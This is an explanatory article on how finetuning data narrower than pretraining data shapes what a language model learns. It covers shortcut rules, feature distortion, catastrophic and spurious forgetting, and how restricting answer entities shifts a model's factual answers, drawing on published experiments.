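# How finetuning data narrower than pretraining data changes what a language model learns

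## What it means for finetuning data to be narrower than pretraining data

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and developers usually train one in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well in a very large and mixed body of text, such as web pages, books, code and forum threads. Some older models learnt to fill in masked tokens instead. During finetuning, developers continue training the network on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions with their answers or conversations in the manner of a helpful assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the wider term "post-training" for techniques that follow initial training, including refining models for specific tasks.

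Finetuning uses far less text than pretraining. For Olmo 3, an open family of models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate phase and 45 billion in post-training, which is less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Those 45 billion tokens are still fairly varied, but many experiments, and many customers who adapt a model to one job, use only a few hundred or a few thousand examples about a single thing. The model may then learn the task its trainers intended, a rule that works only on those examples, or behavior that also appears in very different situations.

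### Distributions, support and entities

A distribution gives every possible example its probability of turning up. If $x$ is an input and $y$ the right output, the distribution of examples splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ describes which inputs occur and how often, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which output is right for a given input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test language systems on new data, treats the pretraining, finetuning and test data as each having its own distribution, any two of which may differ. Test examples are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the finetuning data, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

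The support of a distribution is the set of inputs $x$ with $p(x) > 0$. Finetuning data are narrow when their support covers only a small part of what pretraining covered. Nobody computes the support of a pretraining corpus, and the literal definition is not much use there because a few trillion tokens of web text contain a little of nearly everything. In practice, researchers count concrete things such as people, cities, subjects of conversation, and kinds of question.

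Much of this counting concerns entities, which are named things such as people, cities or companies. A fact about an entity has three parts: a subject, a relation and an answer, as in (Dante, place of birth, Florence). A held-out entity is one that the experimenters exclude from the finetuning set and use for testing. It may still have occurred thousands of times in pretraining, and in most of these experiments it did, because they test whether finetuning on some entities changes how the model handles others it learned about in pretraining.

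As a running example, suppose a model has read about thousands of people in pretraining. Its trainers finetune it on questions of the form "Where was this person born?" for 50 of these people, of whom 24 were born in London, 16 in Paris and 10 in Rome. They hope it will learn to answer birthplace questions about anyone it has read about.

### The ways in which a finetuning set can be narrower

The set of 50 people is narrow in several respects at once, and each of them can vary without the others.

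- Fewer entities as answers: the set covers thousands of people, but all of them come from London, Paris or Rome.
- Fewer entities as subjects: the set covers only 50 people, who come from 50 different cities.
- Fewer combinations of entities: every city appears in some question about distances, but no question pairs a European city with an American one.
- A changed frequency of the same entities: Baku is the answer as often as Moscow, although ordinary text mentions Moscow far more.
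- Fewer tasks: the model practises naming birthplaces and never summarises or translates.
- One topic: the examples include questions, summaries and essays, all of them about medicine.
- One format: every question has four lettered options, and the answer is a single letter.

Missing combinations are easy to overlook because a list of the entities looks complete. For example, 100 cities form 4,950 pairs. If the experimenters split the cities into two groups of 50 and allow only pairs within a group, every city still appears, but only 2,450 pairs remain, less than half. Yang and Park (2026) use this kind of design in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. Each finetuning question involves four cities, either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and the test questions mix the two.

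Changed frequency belongs on the list even though it need not shrink the support, because removal is the limiting case in which an answer's frequency falls to zero. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023) gives two measures that keep frequency and removal apart. The first, entity coverage, is the share of the distinct answers in the test set that also occur as answers in the finetuning set. If the birthplace set's only answers are London, Paris and Rome, and the people in the test set come from 60 cities including those three, coverage is 3 in 60, or 5 per cent. The second is the correlation between how often each answer occurs in the two sets. A finetuning set in which Baku and Moscow are equally common can have full coverage and still correlate poorly with a test set drawn from ordinary text.

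### Narrow, small, unfamiliar and different

People often say "narrow" when they mean one of three other things, and the experiments do not always keep them apart.

The number of examples in a set doesn't determine how narrow it is. If the trainers write 200 versions of each question about the 50 people, they have 10,000 examples, but the set is still as narrow in its entities as before. A set of 50 people picked at random from everyone in the pretraining text is small but drawn from a broad distribution, and their birthplaces will probably be spread across dozens of cities.

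An entity is unfamiliar if the model learned little about it in pretraining. A finetuning set about fifty heads of state is as narrow as one about fifty village mayors who each appear once in the pretraining text. But the model could already answer most of the questions about the heads of state before finetuning, while it has to learn facts about the mayors that it never properly stored.

A finetuning set that departs from the pretraining data without covering less is different but not narrower. For example, questions about where people died are different from questions about where they were born, but they are no narrower if they cover as many people. If trainers select people by birthplace, they change $p(x)$ but not the right answer for each person, which the 2022 survey calls a covariate shift. If they instead falsely teach the model that everyone in the set was born in Oslo, they change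 $p(y \mid x)$, and the model has to unlearn something. The survey calls a change in $p(y \mid x)$ alone a label shift. A set of false birthplaces may well be narrow too, but its effects on the model could come from the falsehood rather than the narrowness.

Experimenters cannot narrow the finetuning data and hold everything else fixed, even in principle, because the number of examples equals the number of entities times the examples per entity. Someone who cuts the people from 5,000 to 50 must either accept a set a hundred times smaller or repeat each person a hundred times as often, and heavy repetition might have effects of its own. A selection rule such as "born in London, Paris or Rome" also tends to pick people whom the pretraining text mentions a lot. Experimenters usually measure these quantities and control for them statistically. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes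 After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) controls for the number of answers, the number of finetuning subjects, the frequency of the subjects in a large pretraining corpus and the model's accuracy on the original facts before finetuning, first separately and then all together.

### Which rules fit the fifty people

Finetuning adjusts the weights until the model gives the right answers on the 50 examples in the finetuning set. Quite different rules produce those same answers, and finetuning does not determine which one the model uses.

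The intended rule is to recall what the model learned in pretraining about the person's birthplace and output it. The model could do equally well by memorising which city goes with each of the 50 names, without using anything else it has read. It could also use recall but choose only among London, Paris and Rome, picking the city that pretraining connects most strongly with the person. If the sound of the names happens to match the cities, the model can go by that, answering Rome for Italian names, Paris for French ones and London for the rest.

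"Always answer with the most common city" often appears in such lists, but strictly it does not belong in this one, because it gets the 24 Londoners right and the other 26 people wrong. It still matters as a fallback, since memorising the 50 names gives a model no answer for a new person, and London is then a reasonable guess. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, write the most-common-answer rule as a probability that depends only on the relation, $P(o \mid r)$, where $o$ is the answer and $r$ is the relation. The name rule also depends on the words of the subject's name, $P(o \mid r, w_1, \dots, w_n)$. A simple statistical model could learn both patterns from the finetuning set without any pretraining.

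A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training set without the intended computation and fails when the data change. By that definition, the memorised table, the choice among three cities and the guess from names are all shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses a narrower definition. It classes a rule that fails on new examples from the same distribution as overfitting, and calls a rule a shortcut only if it works on those examples but fails out-of-distribution. The distinction matters because machine learning models are usually tested on a random split of the data, where the test examples are as narrow as the training examples. If the trainers finetune on 40 of the people and test on the other 10, the memorised table fails, but a model that can name only London, Paris and Rome passes, because the test people all come from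 those cities.

We can tell the rules apart by testing on people for whom they give different answers. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) sorts test questions into three groups: those that rephrase a training question, new questions whose answer appeared in training, and new questions with a new answer. The same scheme works here if we also split the second group by whether the person's name reveals the city.

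| Rule | The same 50 people, question reworded | New people from the three cities, name fits the city | New people from the three cities, name misleads | New people from other cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the stored birthplace | right | right | right | right |
| Recall, but only among the three cities | right | right | right | wrong |
| Guess one of the three from the name | right | right | wrong | wrong |
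| Memorised table of 50 names | right | chance | chance | wrong |
| Always London | 24 of 50 | Londoners only | Londoners only | wrong |

The new people should be ones whose birthplace the model could already give before finetuning, because otherwise a failure may only mean that the model never knew the answer. *E-BERT* (2019) describes a filter that can help find people with misleading names. It tests the model on the first name and the surname separately, and removes anyone for whom either name alone yields the right answer. The filter is also useful in the last column, because a name rule can draw on pretraining as well as on the 50 examples. A model that has never stored a politician's birthplace may still guess Lisbon from a Portuguese surname. As a further control, Zhong and her co-authors train a network of the same design from random weights on the same facts. This network has no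 pretraining to recall, so whatever it gets right about new people must come from regularities in the finetuning set.

A real network need not follow a single rule. It could recall birthplaces for famous people and guess from names for obscure ones, and its scores would then lie between the rows of the table. It is also hard to say which columns are out-of-distribution, because only the people and cities change from question to question. As Kazemi and colleagues point out, traditional definitions are hard to apply when training and test questions share a template. New people from London are in-distribution if we treat the 50 as a sample of people born in the three cities, but out-of-distribution if we treat the 50 as the whole support, so it is safer to state which entities are new and in which role.

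### Four things to measure

"What the model learnt" is too vague to measure, but it can be divided into four quantities, each of which needs to be measured before and after finetuning.

Accuracy is easiest to obtain on inputs similar to the finetuning data, such as reworded questions about the same people or new questions with the same restrictions as the finetuning set. A high score on these inputs shows little more than that training worked.

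Accuracy on held-out entities is the share of correct answers to questions where finetuning left out either the person or the city that is the answer. If the test people come from the three cities in the same proportions as the 50, always answering "London" scores 48 per cent, which could be mistaken for partial success. Mehri and Schütze compute accuracy separately for each answer and then average over the answers, so always answering "London" scores one in three.

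Internal change is what happened inside the network. One can compare the weights directly, or compare representations, a representation being the pattern of activations by which the model encodes an input or an entity. For an input $x$, with $h(x)$ the activations at some layer, a simple measure is the squared distance

$$\lVert h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x) \rVert^2$$

averaged over many inputs. The distance alone does not show whether the change did harm. Activations can move a long way while the answers stay the same, and a short move in the wrong direction can alter them. Researchers therefore often add a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a fact such as the birthplace off the activations. If the probe still finds Lisbon for a person about whom the finetuned model answers London, the information is present and the model has stopped using it.

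Behaviour on unrelated inputs means how the model responds to anything the finetuning set was not about, such as a question about the capital of Peru, a long division problem or a request for advice. The model may have forgotten things, begun to answer "London" when the question doesn't call for a city, or changed its tone. The finetuning set has no examples that would correct these changes, which is one reason some researchers hold that narrow finetuning differs in kind from the mixed training that commercial models receive. Behaviour on unrelated inputs is also the hardest of the four to measure, because there is no natural limit to the inputs a tester could try. A model that shows no change on a thousand arithmetic problems may still give different advice.

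## How updates on narrow data reach inputs that were never shown

Finetuning lowers the average error on the finetuning set. As a sum over inputs, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y(x)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output, $y(x)$ for the right answer and $\ell$ for the error on one input. An input outside the support has $p(x) = 0$ and drops out of the sum. So the loss cannot separate the rules that fit the 50 people, even though one of them gives Lisbon for a Portuguese politician and another gives London.

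The answer about the politician can still change during finetuning, because a network doesn't have separate weights for each input. A step that improves the answer about one person changes weights that the model also uses for everybody else. The finished model's behavior outside the support therefore depends on its initial weights and the path that training took.

### One training step by hand

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this in a network with two linear layers. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into a short list of numbers, its features, and an output layer $v$ combines the features into a single output:

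$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

Pretraining has supplied $B$, while the output layer is new. Suppose we train on one example $(x, y)$ with half the squared error as the loss, and write $e = v^\top B x - y$ for the error. The gradients are

$$\nabla_v = e\,Bx, \qquad \nabla_B = e\,v\,x^\top$$

and a training step at learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times each of them. The features of some other input $x'$ then move by

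$$\Delta(Bx') = -\eta\,e\,(x^\top x')\,v$$

The factor $x^\top x'$ measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they are orthogonal, it is zero and the features of $x'$ do not change. This holds for any number of training examples, as long as $x'$ is orthogonal to all of them.

The output layer, however, multiplies the features of every input. When $x'$ is orthogonal to $x$, its output changes by

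$$\Delta f(x') = -\eta\,e\,(Bx)^\top (Bx')$$

which depends on the overlap between the features. That overlap can be large even where the raw inputs have nothing in common, because pretraining tends to give related inputs similar features.

In an example with two orthogonal inputs, the first of length one, the model is trained only on input 1, with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The output for input 1 starts at 0.2, so the error is −0.8. The output weights gain $0.5 \times 0.8 \times (1, 0) = (0.4, 0)$, and the features of input 1 gain $0.5 \times 0.8 \times (0.2, 0.5) = (0.08, 0.2)$.

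| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Features of input 1 | (1, 0) | (1.08, 0.2) |
| Features of input 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Output weights | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| Output for input 1 | 0.20 | 0.748 |
| Output for input 2 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The output for input 2 rises by almost half, although the network never trained on it and its features did not move.

Whether the rise is an improvement depends on the right answer for input 2, and the training set contains no information about that answer. Suppose it is also 1. The first step then helps, but with further training the output for input 1 reaches its target while the output for input 2 stops at about 0.87. Freezing the features and training only the output weights would have brought both outputs to 1. In full finetuning, the features of input 1 also grew, so smaller output weights were enough to fit input 1, and the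 weights stopped short of the values that input 2 needed. If the right answer for input 2 is instead 0.52, both procedures make its output worse, but full finetuning does so by less.

### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues call this uneven movement feature distortion. Their theorem assumes that the pretrained features suit both the training inputs and the new ones, that the training inputs leave many directions of the input space uncovered, and that the output layer starts from random values or zero. If the features are good enough, the out-of-distribution error of full finetuning then stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early does not prevent this error.

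The argument is that full finetuning never moves the features of inputs orthogonal to the training set, so the network can do well on those inputs only if its output layer gets close to the ideal one. But the features of the training inputs change along with the output layer. By the time the output layer is close to ideal, those features have moved so much that the ideal output layer no longer fits them, and the network must get one group of inputs or the other wrong. Training only the output layer avoids this problem, and as the pretrained features approach perfection, its out-of-distribution error becomes negligible next to that of full finetuning. It does worse in-distribution when the features are imperfect, because it cannot adjust them.

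They tested the prediction on image classifiers, using ten pairs of training and test distributions. In some pairs, the training data is narrow in the same way as the birthplace set. In Living-17, for example, the "bear" class contains black bears and sloth bears in training, and brown bears and polar bears in the test. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | In-distribution, average | Out-of-distribution, average | Living-17, new subtypes | CIFAR-10.1, near-copy of training data |
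|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 77.8 | 92.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Output layer first, then full finetuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 82.6 | 93.5 |

Training only the output layer scored higher than full finetuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. Full finetuning scored higher on the other two, whose designers had tried to reproduce the training distribution. It also scored higher on Living-17 when the team started from a weaker pretrained network, with 71 per cent against 66. Even when the team used the out-of-distribution test itself to pick the learning rate and the stopping point, full finetuning averaged only 61.3 per cent, against 67.1 for training the output layer alone.

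The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy gap. On Living-17, full finetuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the out-of-distribution features still moved almost 90% as far. In the linear model, the features of orthogonal inputs do not move at all. An exact match isn't expected, because photographs of different bears, for example, overlap a great deal, and a deep network isn't linear.

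The theorem's bound shrinks as the initial output layer gets closer to the ideal, so Kumar and colleagues first train the output layer with everything else frozen, then finetune the whole network. The errors are already small by the time the features start to change, and on Living-17 the features moved about a twentieth as far as under ordinary finetuning. Training in this order gave the best average results both in- and out-of-distribution (see the table).

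How much of this applies to language models is less clear. A language model finetuned to produce text usually keeps its pretrained output layer, so it lacks the random output layer that causes the problem in the theorem, but large early errors can still occur. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on the damage to old abilities and proposes smaller learning rates for high-loss batches. The bound is largest when the loss is high, typically early in finetuning. Inputs to a language model also share far more than the output layer, so narrow training can draw attention away from the subject of a question or change how the model represents entities internally.

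### What counts as forgetting

In this literature, forgetting means that after finetuning, a model gets worse at something it could do before. People call it catastrophic when the drop is drastic. The traditional explanation is that updates for the new task overwrite the weights that held the old one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives this explanation, in which the old knowledge is destroyed and only retraining can restore it.

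A falling score is weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) describes a model that lost points on further tests after training that combined learning grade-school mathematics with deliberately forgetting another task. The scores fell partly because the model often failed to answer in the multiple-choice format that the scoring required, which the paper calls superficial forgetting.

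*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish lost knowledge from lost access to it. The researchers invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university, and pretrained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them. They then finetuned it to answer questions about this first group, and then questions about 20,000 new people. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

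Finetuning the damaged model for one pass on the questions about half of the original people also restored its accuracy on the other half. Accuracy on that second half returned to nearly 100 per cent for models from the first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent for the model at the end of the stage. The recovery data contained no facts about the people in the test, so any right answers had to come from what the model still stored. The model had kept nearly all of its knowledge about the original people, although it had stopped producing most of it.

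### A thin wrapper over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already proposed an explanation for such results in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argued that finetuning rarely changes the abilities a model acquired in pretraining. It usually adds a small transformation on top of them, which they called a wrapper, and removing the wrapper restores the old behaviour.

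One study's main experiment uses small transformers pretrained on artificial strings of letters. A marker at the start of each string specifies the task, such as counting the a's. The researchers then finetuned the model to count only b's, and in some versions of the finetuning set, every string contained exactly one more b than a. A model that can already count a's could get those examples right by counting the a's and adding one. This shortcut fails on any string where the difference isn't one.

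Jain and colleagues also varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that involved counting b's, setting it at 0.1, 10 or 30 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the finetuned model generally did well only on strings where the shortcut worked, and its accuracy at counting a's collapsed. At the higher shares, it learned to count b's properly as long as the shortcut failed on some finetuning examples.

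They examined the models that had taken the shortcut in several ways:

- Pruning: after finetuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and made the counting of b's worse.
- Probing: a linear probe could still read the number of a's off the intermediate layers about as well as before finetuning. The exception was a model with little practice on b's and the higher of two learning rates, where the probe's accuracy dropped.
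- Reverse finetuning: the model with little practice relearned to count a's in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count b's in pretraining, and then had to learn a's, took 4,500.

The pruning result is the most convincing of these, because deleting a handful of neurons seems unlikely to recreate an ability that no longer existed. The saving in reverse finetuning is only a third in the case where the wrapper is supposed to explain the collapse. Models with more training on b's recovered much faster, in 100 to 1,000 steps.

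A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues finetuned them to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. The mildest method of removal hardly worked, leaving a twist in 44 or 69 per cent of the stories, depending on the learning rate. A harsher method, which added randomisation, reduced this to 12 per cent, the same as a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models finetuned with the harsher method wrote twists in 56 and 44 per cent of their stories, compared with 31 per cent for the control. After 3,000 steps, all three were between 75 and 81 per cent. The ability had therefore survived in a form that sped up relearning, though the comparison is little evidence of how complete it was.

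Later work also finds that old abilities often survive, but it conflicts with parts of the wrapper account. Jain and colleagues often found their wrappers in the later half of the network, whereas Zheng and colleagues traced the collapse in their biography model largely to the bottom layers, including the embeddings that represent the input tokens. When they froze the bottom layers during the second round of finetuning, accuracy on the old questions ended at 44 per cent instead of 11, compared with 22 for the best of the other methods they tried. Even then, the model could not use much of the knowledge that the recovery test detected.

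Finetuning can do more than add a wrapper for one task. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) took a model that could already solve seven kinds of geometry problem about real cities and finetuned it on problems about invented ones. Training on some kinds of problem let the model use the new cities in all the other kinds, which a wrapper for one task would not explain.

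### A shift in which task the model infers

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan put forward a different account in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, which first appeared in 2023. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises the claim as finetuning skewing the model's implicit inference of the task without erasing its capabilities. We can write the idea as a sum over the tasks $t$ that a prompt $x$ might call for:

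$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, t)$$

On this account, finetuning mostly changes which task the model infers it is facing, and has less effect on how it performs that task.

Suppose a model receives only the words "Marie Curie". Before finetuning, it might assign a 3 per cent probability to naming her birthplace and most of the rest to continuing with a biography. After finetuning on birthplace questions, the probability of naming her birthplace might be 90 per cent, and the model answers "Warsaw". It could still write the biography if the prompt made clear that this was the task.

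The wrapper and task-inference accounts overlap, because a wrapper could shift the model's guess about the task, but they suggest different tests. If the problem is task inference, a clearer prompt should restore the old behaviour without changing the weights, whereas Jain and colleagues had to delete neurons or train the model again.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the shift inside four chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. For a given task, they found the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that contributed most to producing the right answer, and added up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is a function vector, a compact internal signal for "do this task".

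In one study, researchers finetuned each model on several tasks in sequence with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights. They conclude that forgetting happens mainly because the model activates the wrong function, while the functions themselves survive. As evidence, they report that holding the function vectors steady during training substantially reduces forgetting.

Some of their scores fit this well. In one sequence of tasks, Llama 2 7B's object-counting score fell to 67 per cent of its original level after the second task, then rose to 122 per cent after the fourth. An overwritten ability should not recover like that unless the later tasks taught it again.

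Another of their results fits the account poorly. They tested general abilities in two ways, with the question alone and with five worked examples before it. Examples make the task clearer, so if finetuning had only biased the model's guess about the task, scores with examples should have fallen less. Instead, they fell more in all twelve combinations of model and task sequence. After a sequence of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B lost 4.5 points on questions alone and 19.6 points with examples. In two of its three sequences, Llama 2 13B improved on questions alone while its scores with examples dropped.

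A defender of this account could reply that finetuning damaged the step in which the model infers a task from examples, which would still count as a failure of inference. But then a clear prompt cannot always undo the shift, and the main prediction that set this account apart from the others was that clear prompts would undo it.

### How long the old abilities last

Both accounts describe a model at one point in its finetuning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, followed models for much longer. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has, for example, six possible expansions, all with the same meaning. They then finetuned the models on text that used only three of the six. The data were otherwise unchanged, so they contained no new rules, and nothing in them directly penalised the omitted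 expansions.

At the start of finetuning, about half of the expansions the model generated were ones that had been deleted from the finetuning text. That share quickly fell to nearly zero. But when a prompt contained a deleted expansion, the model still represented it the same way as its permitted synonyms and used it correctly to predict what came next. Up to this point, the result looks like a wrapper over an intact ability. After training for orders of magnitude longer, the model no longer represented deleted expansions the same way as their synonyms, and it got worse at predicting what followed them.

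Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to accumulated noise. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but if their direction is random it travels only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t_{\text{steady}} \sim \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \sim \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

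steps. Across three learning rates, the time until the model stopped generating deleted expansions followed the first formula and the time until the representations decayed followed the second. The decay also went ahead on schedule when they changed the loss so that it no longer pushed already suppressed tokens down any further. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed the decay, and in some runs prevented it.

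In natural language, the gap between a model's output changing and its internal encoding deteriorating looks smaller. An eight-layer model pretrained on English and French, then finetuned on English alone, stopped writing French well before step 100, and its internal encoding of French sentences began to deteriorate soon after that step. The model recovered French at once if French text returned before the deterioration began, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. English and Turkish gave a similar result, but two small code models showed the gap only in limited cases.

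These formulas also imply that a lower learning rate reduces random drift if training stops as soon as the new behaviour is in place. In that case, $t$ is proportional to $1/\eta$, so the drift is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{1/\eta} = \sqrt{\eta}$. A learning rate one tenth as large would produce the same new behaviour with about a third of the drift.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found a similar pattern in larger models, though they measured test scores rather than representations and lowered the batch size along with the learning rate. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools, using two settings. The model trained with the lower learning rate and batch size scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a suite of earlier abilities that included coding, instruction following and general knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B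 and a different new task, one setting led to essentially no decline in earlier abilities and a larger gain on the new task than the supervised baseline it was meant to improve on.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, supervised finetuning on a new task must cause some forgetting. One condition is that the teacher's answers favour a style more strongly in one class than in the other. Reinforcement finetuning, which rewards the model's own answers, keeps perfect accuracy in the same setting. The proof is compatible with the results of Joshi and colleagues, because some forgetting can occur and still be too small to notice. Their results also mean that an experiment that uses only one, high learning rate can make narrow data look more destructive than they have to be.

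## Restricting the entities that appear as answers

A model finetuned on factual questions does much better on test questions whose answers also occurred in the finetuning set. Lewis and colleagues measured the gap on three standard question sets, in which 58 to 72 per cent of the test answers also occur in training. The scores below are percentages of exactly right answers on one of them, Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Both models answer from memory.

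| Model | Training question, reworded | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |

BART almost never gave a correct answer that had not appeared as an answer in its finetuning data. A program that found the most similar finetuning question and returned its answer scored 26.7 per cent on the whole test, slightly above BART's 26.5.

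These scores don't show that finetuning harmed the model. Questions with new answers are probably harder for any model, because common answers such as countries and public figures usually appear in training too, as Lewis and colleagues point out. Systems that search Wikipedia before answering also did worse on them. Measuring the effect of finetuning requires asking the same questions before and after it.

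### Task learning, frequency shock and range shift

Kazemi and colleagues made that comparison with T5, an older family of models pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. They wrote each question as a sentence with a gap, such as "Barack Obama is a ___ by profession", so that T5 could be tested on it before any finetuning. Most of their results are for the 11-billion-parameter version, but they repeated the main comparison with a 60-million-parameter version.

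They explain the results by three effects of finetuning:

- Task learning: the model learns what the question means and what kind of answer it calls for, such as a city and not a country.
- Frequency shock: the model's answers shift towards the frequencies in the finetuning set. It names rare entities too often if they occur among the finetuning answers, and common entities too seldom if they don't occur there often enough.
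- Range shift: the model mostly gives answers that occurred in the finetuning set. This can count as an extreme case of frequency shock.

To predict how much harm the last two will do, they use entity coverage and the correlation between answer frequencies. If $\Phi_F(e)$ and $\Phi_T(e)$ are the numbers of finetuning and test questions whose answer is the entity $e$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{e : \Phi_T(e) > 0 \text{ and } \Phi_F(e) > 0\}|}{|\{e : \Phi_T(e) > 0\}|}$$

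and the correlation, taken over all entities that occur as answers in either set, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_e (\Phi_F(e) - \bar\Phi_F)(\Phi_T(e) - \bar\Phi_T)}{\sqrt{\sum_e (\Phi_F(e) - \bar\Phi_F)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e (\Phi_T(e) - \bar\Phi_T)^2}}$$

If both sets have the same answers in the same numbers, coverage and correlation are both 1.

### Three splits of the same kind of fact

Kazemi and colleagues built their data from three collections of facts drawn from the public database Wikidata. All three cover the same 41 relations. In two of them, LAMA and LPAQA, a few common answers account for many of the facts, as they do in Wikidata. The third, LANKA, has the same number of facts for every answer within a relation, so in it Baku is the birthplace of as many people as London.

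| Split | Finetuning facts | Test facts | Coverage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mismatch | LPAQA | LAMA | 83.8% | 0.68 |
| Medium mismatch | LANKA | LAMA | 95.8% | 0.30 |
| High mismatch | One group of answers from all three | The remaining answers | 0% | −0.02 |

Each split has the same number of finetuning questions (30,000). Coverage is higher in the medium split than in the low one, so missing answers cannot explain a worse result in the medium split.

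The next table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's top answer was right, averaged over the relations. The "worked examples" column gives results for the large model with its original weights and ten solved questions of the same kind in the prompt.

| Split | Large, before | Large, worked examples | Large, after finetuning | Small, before | Small, after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
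| Low mismatch | 35.2 | 47.0 | 51.9 | 18.4 | 28.5 |
| Medium mismatch | 35.2 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 18.4 | 25.9 |
| High mismatch | 19.5 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

On the low-mismatch split, finetuning raised the large model's accuracy by 16.7 points. The gain was half as large when the finetuning answers were evenly spread, and finetuning with disjoint answers made the model slightly worse. The small model lost more than half of its accuracy on the disjoint split. With only two model sizes, it is hard to say how the loss would change in a much larger model.

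The worked examples help separate the effects. They also come from the finetuning set, so on the disjoint split none of them contains a test answer, yet they raised accuracy by 7.5 points. The large model could evidently learn how to interpret the questions without becoming less able to produce other answers. Finetuning taught it this and more, but also made it less able to produce those answers, which left it 9 points behind.

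After finetuning, the large model ranked the right answer first less often on this split, but the answer was among its top five for 32.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 31.7 per cent before. Much of the model's loss therefore came from how it ranked its answers. In the small model, the top-five score also fell, from 16.4 to 9.7 per cent.

The design may slightly exaggerate the harm. The team trained for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, which in the disjoint split is restricted to the same answers as the finetuning set. This selection favors checkpoints that give those answers, and an earlier checkpoint might have done better on questions with other answers.

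### How individual answers changed

To see frequency shock directly, Kazemi and colleagues picked ten common cities, including London, Tokyo and Moscow, and ten places that are rare as answers, including Tirana, Oldham and Parma. Some of the rare places, such as Kentucky and Myanmar, are not cities. After finetuning on the evenly spread answers, the large model named the common cities almost a third less often and the rare places six times as often. The share of its common-city answers that were correct rose from 41.2 to 68.5 per cent, while the share for rare places fell from 47.9 to 14.4 per cent.

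These figures imply that the number of right answers naming a common city rose slightly, because the model mainly stopped naming common cities when they were the wrong answer. Wrong answers naming a rare place became about ten times as frequent.

The team also went through the large model's answers to the birthplace questions by hand.

| Birthplace questions | Low mismatch | Medium mismatch | High mismatch |
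|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 944 | 944 | 1,068 |
| Right before finetuning | 115 | 115 | 63 |
| Of these, still right after | 89 | 57 | 3 |
| Newly right after finetuning | 126 | 65 | 2 |
| Right after finetuning | 215 | 122 | 5 |

On the disjoint split, finetuning replaced 60 of the 63 right answers with wrong ones, and 59 of those wrong answers came from the finetuning set. The average over all relations fell by only 1.5 points, so it does not reveal drops as large as this one.

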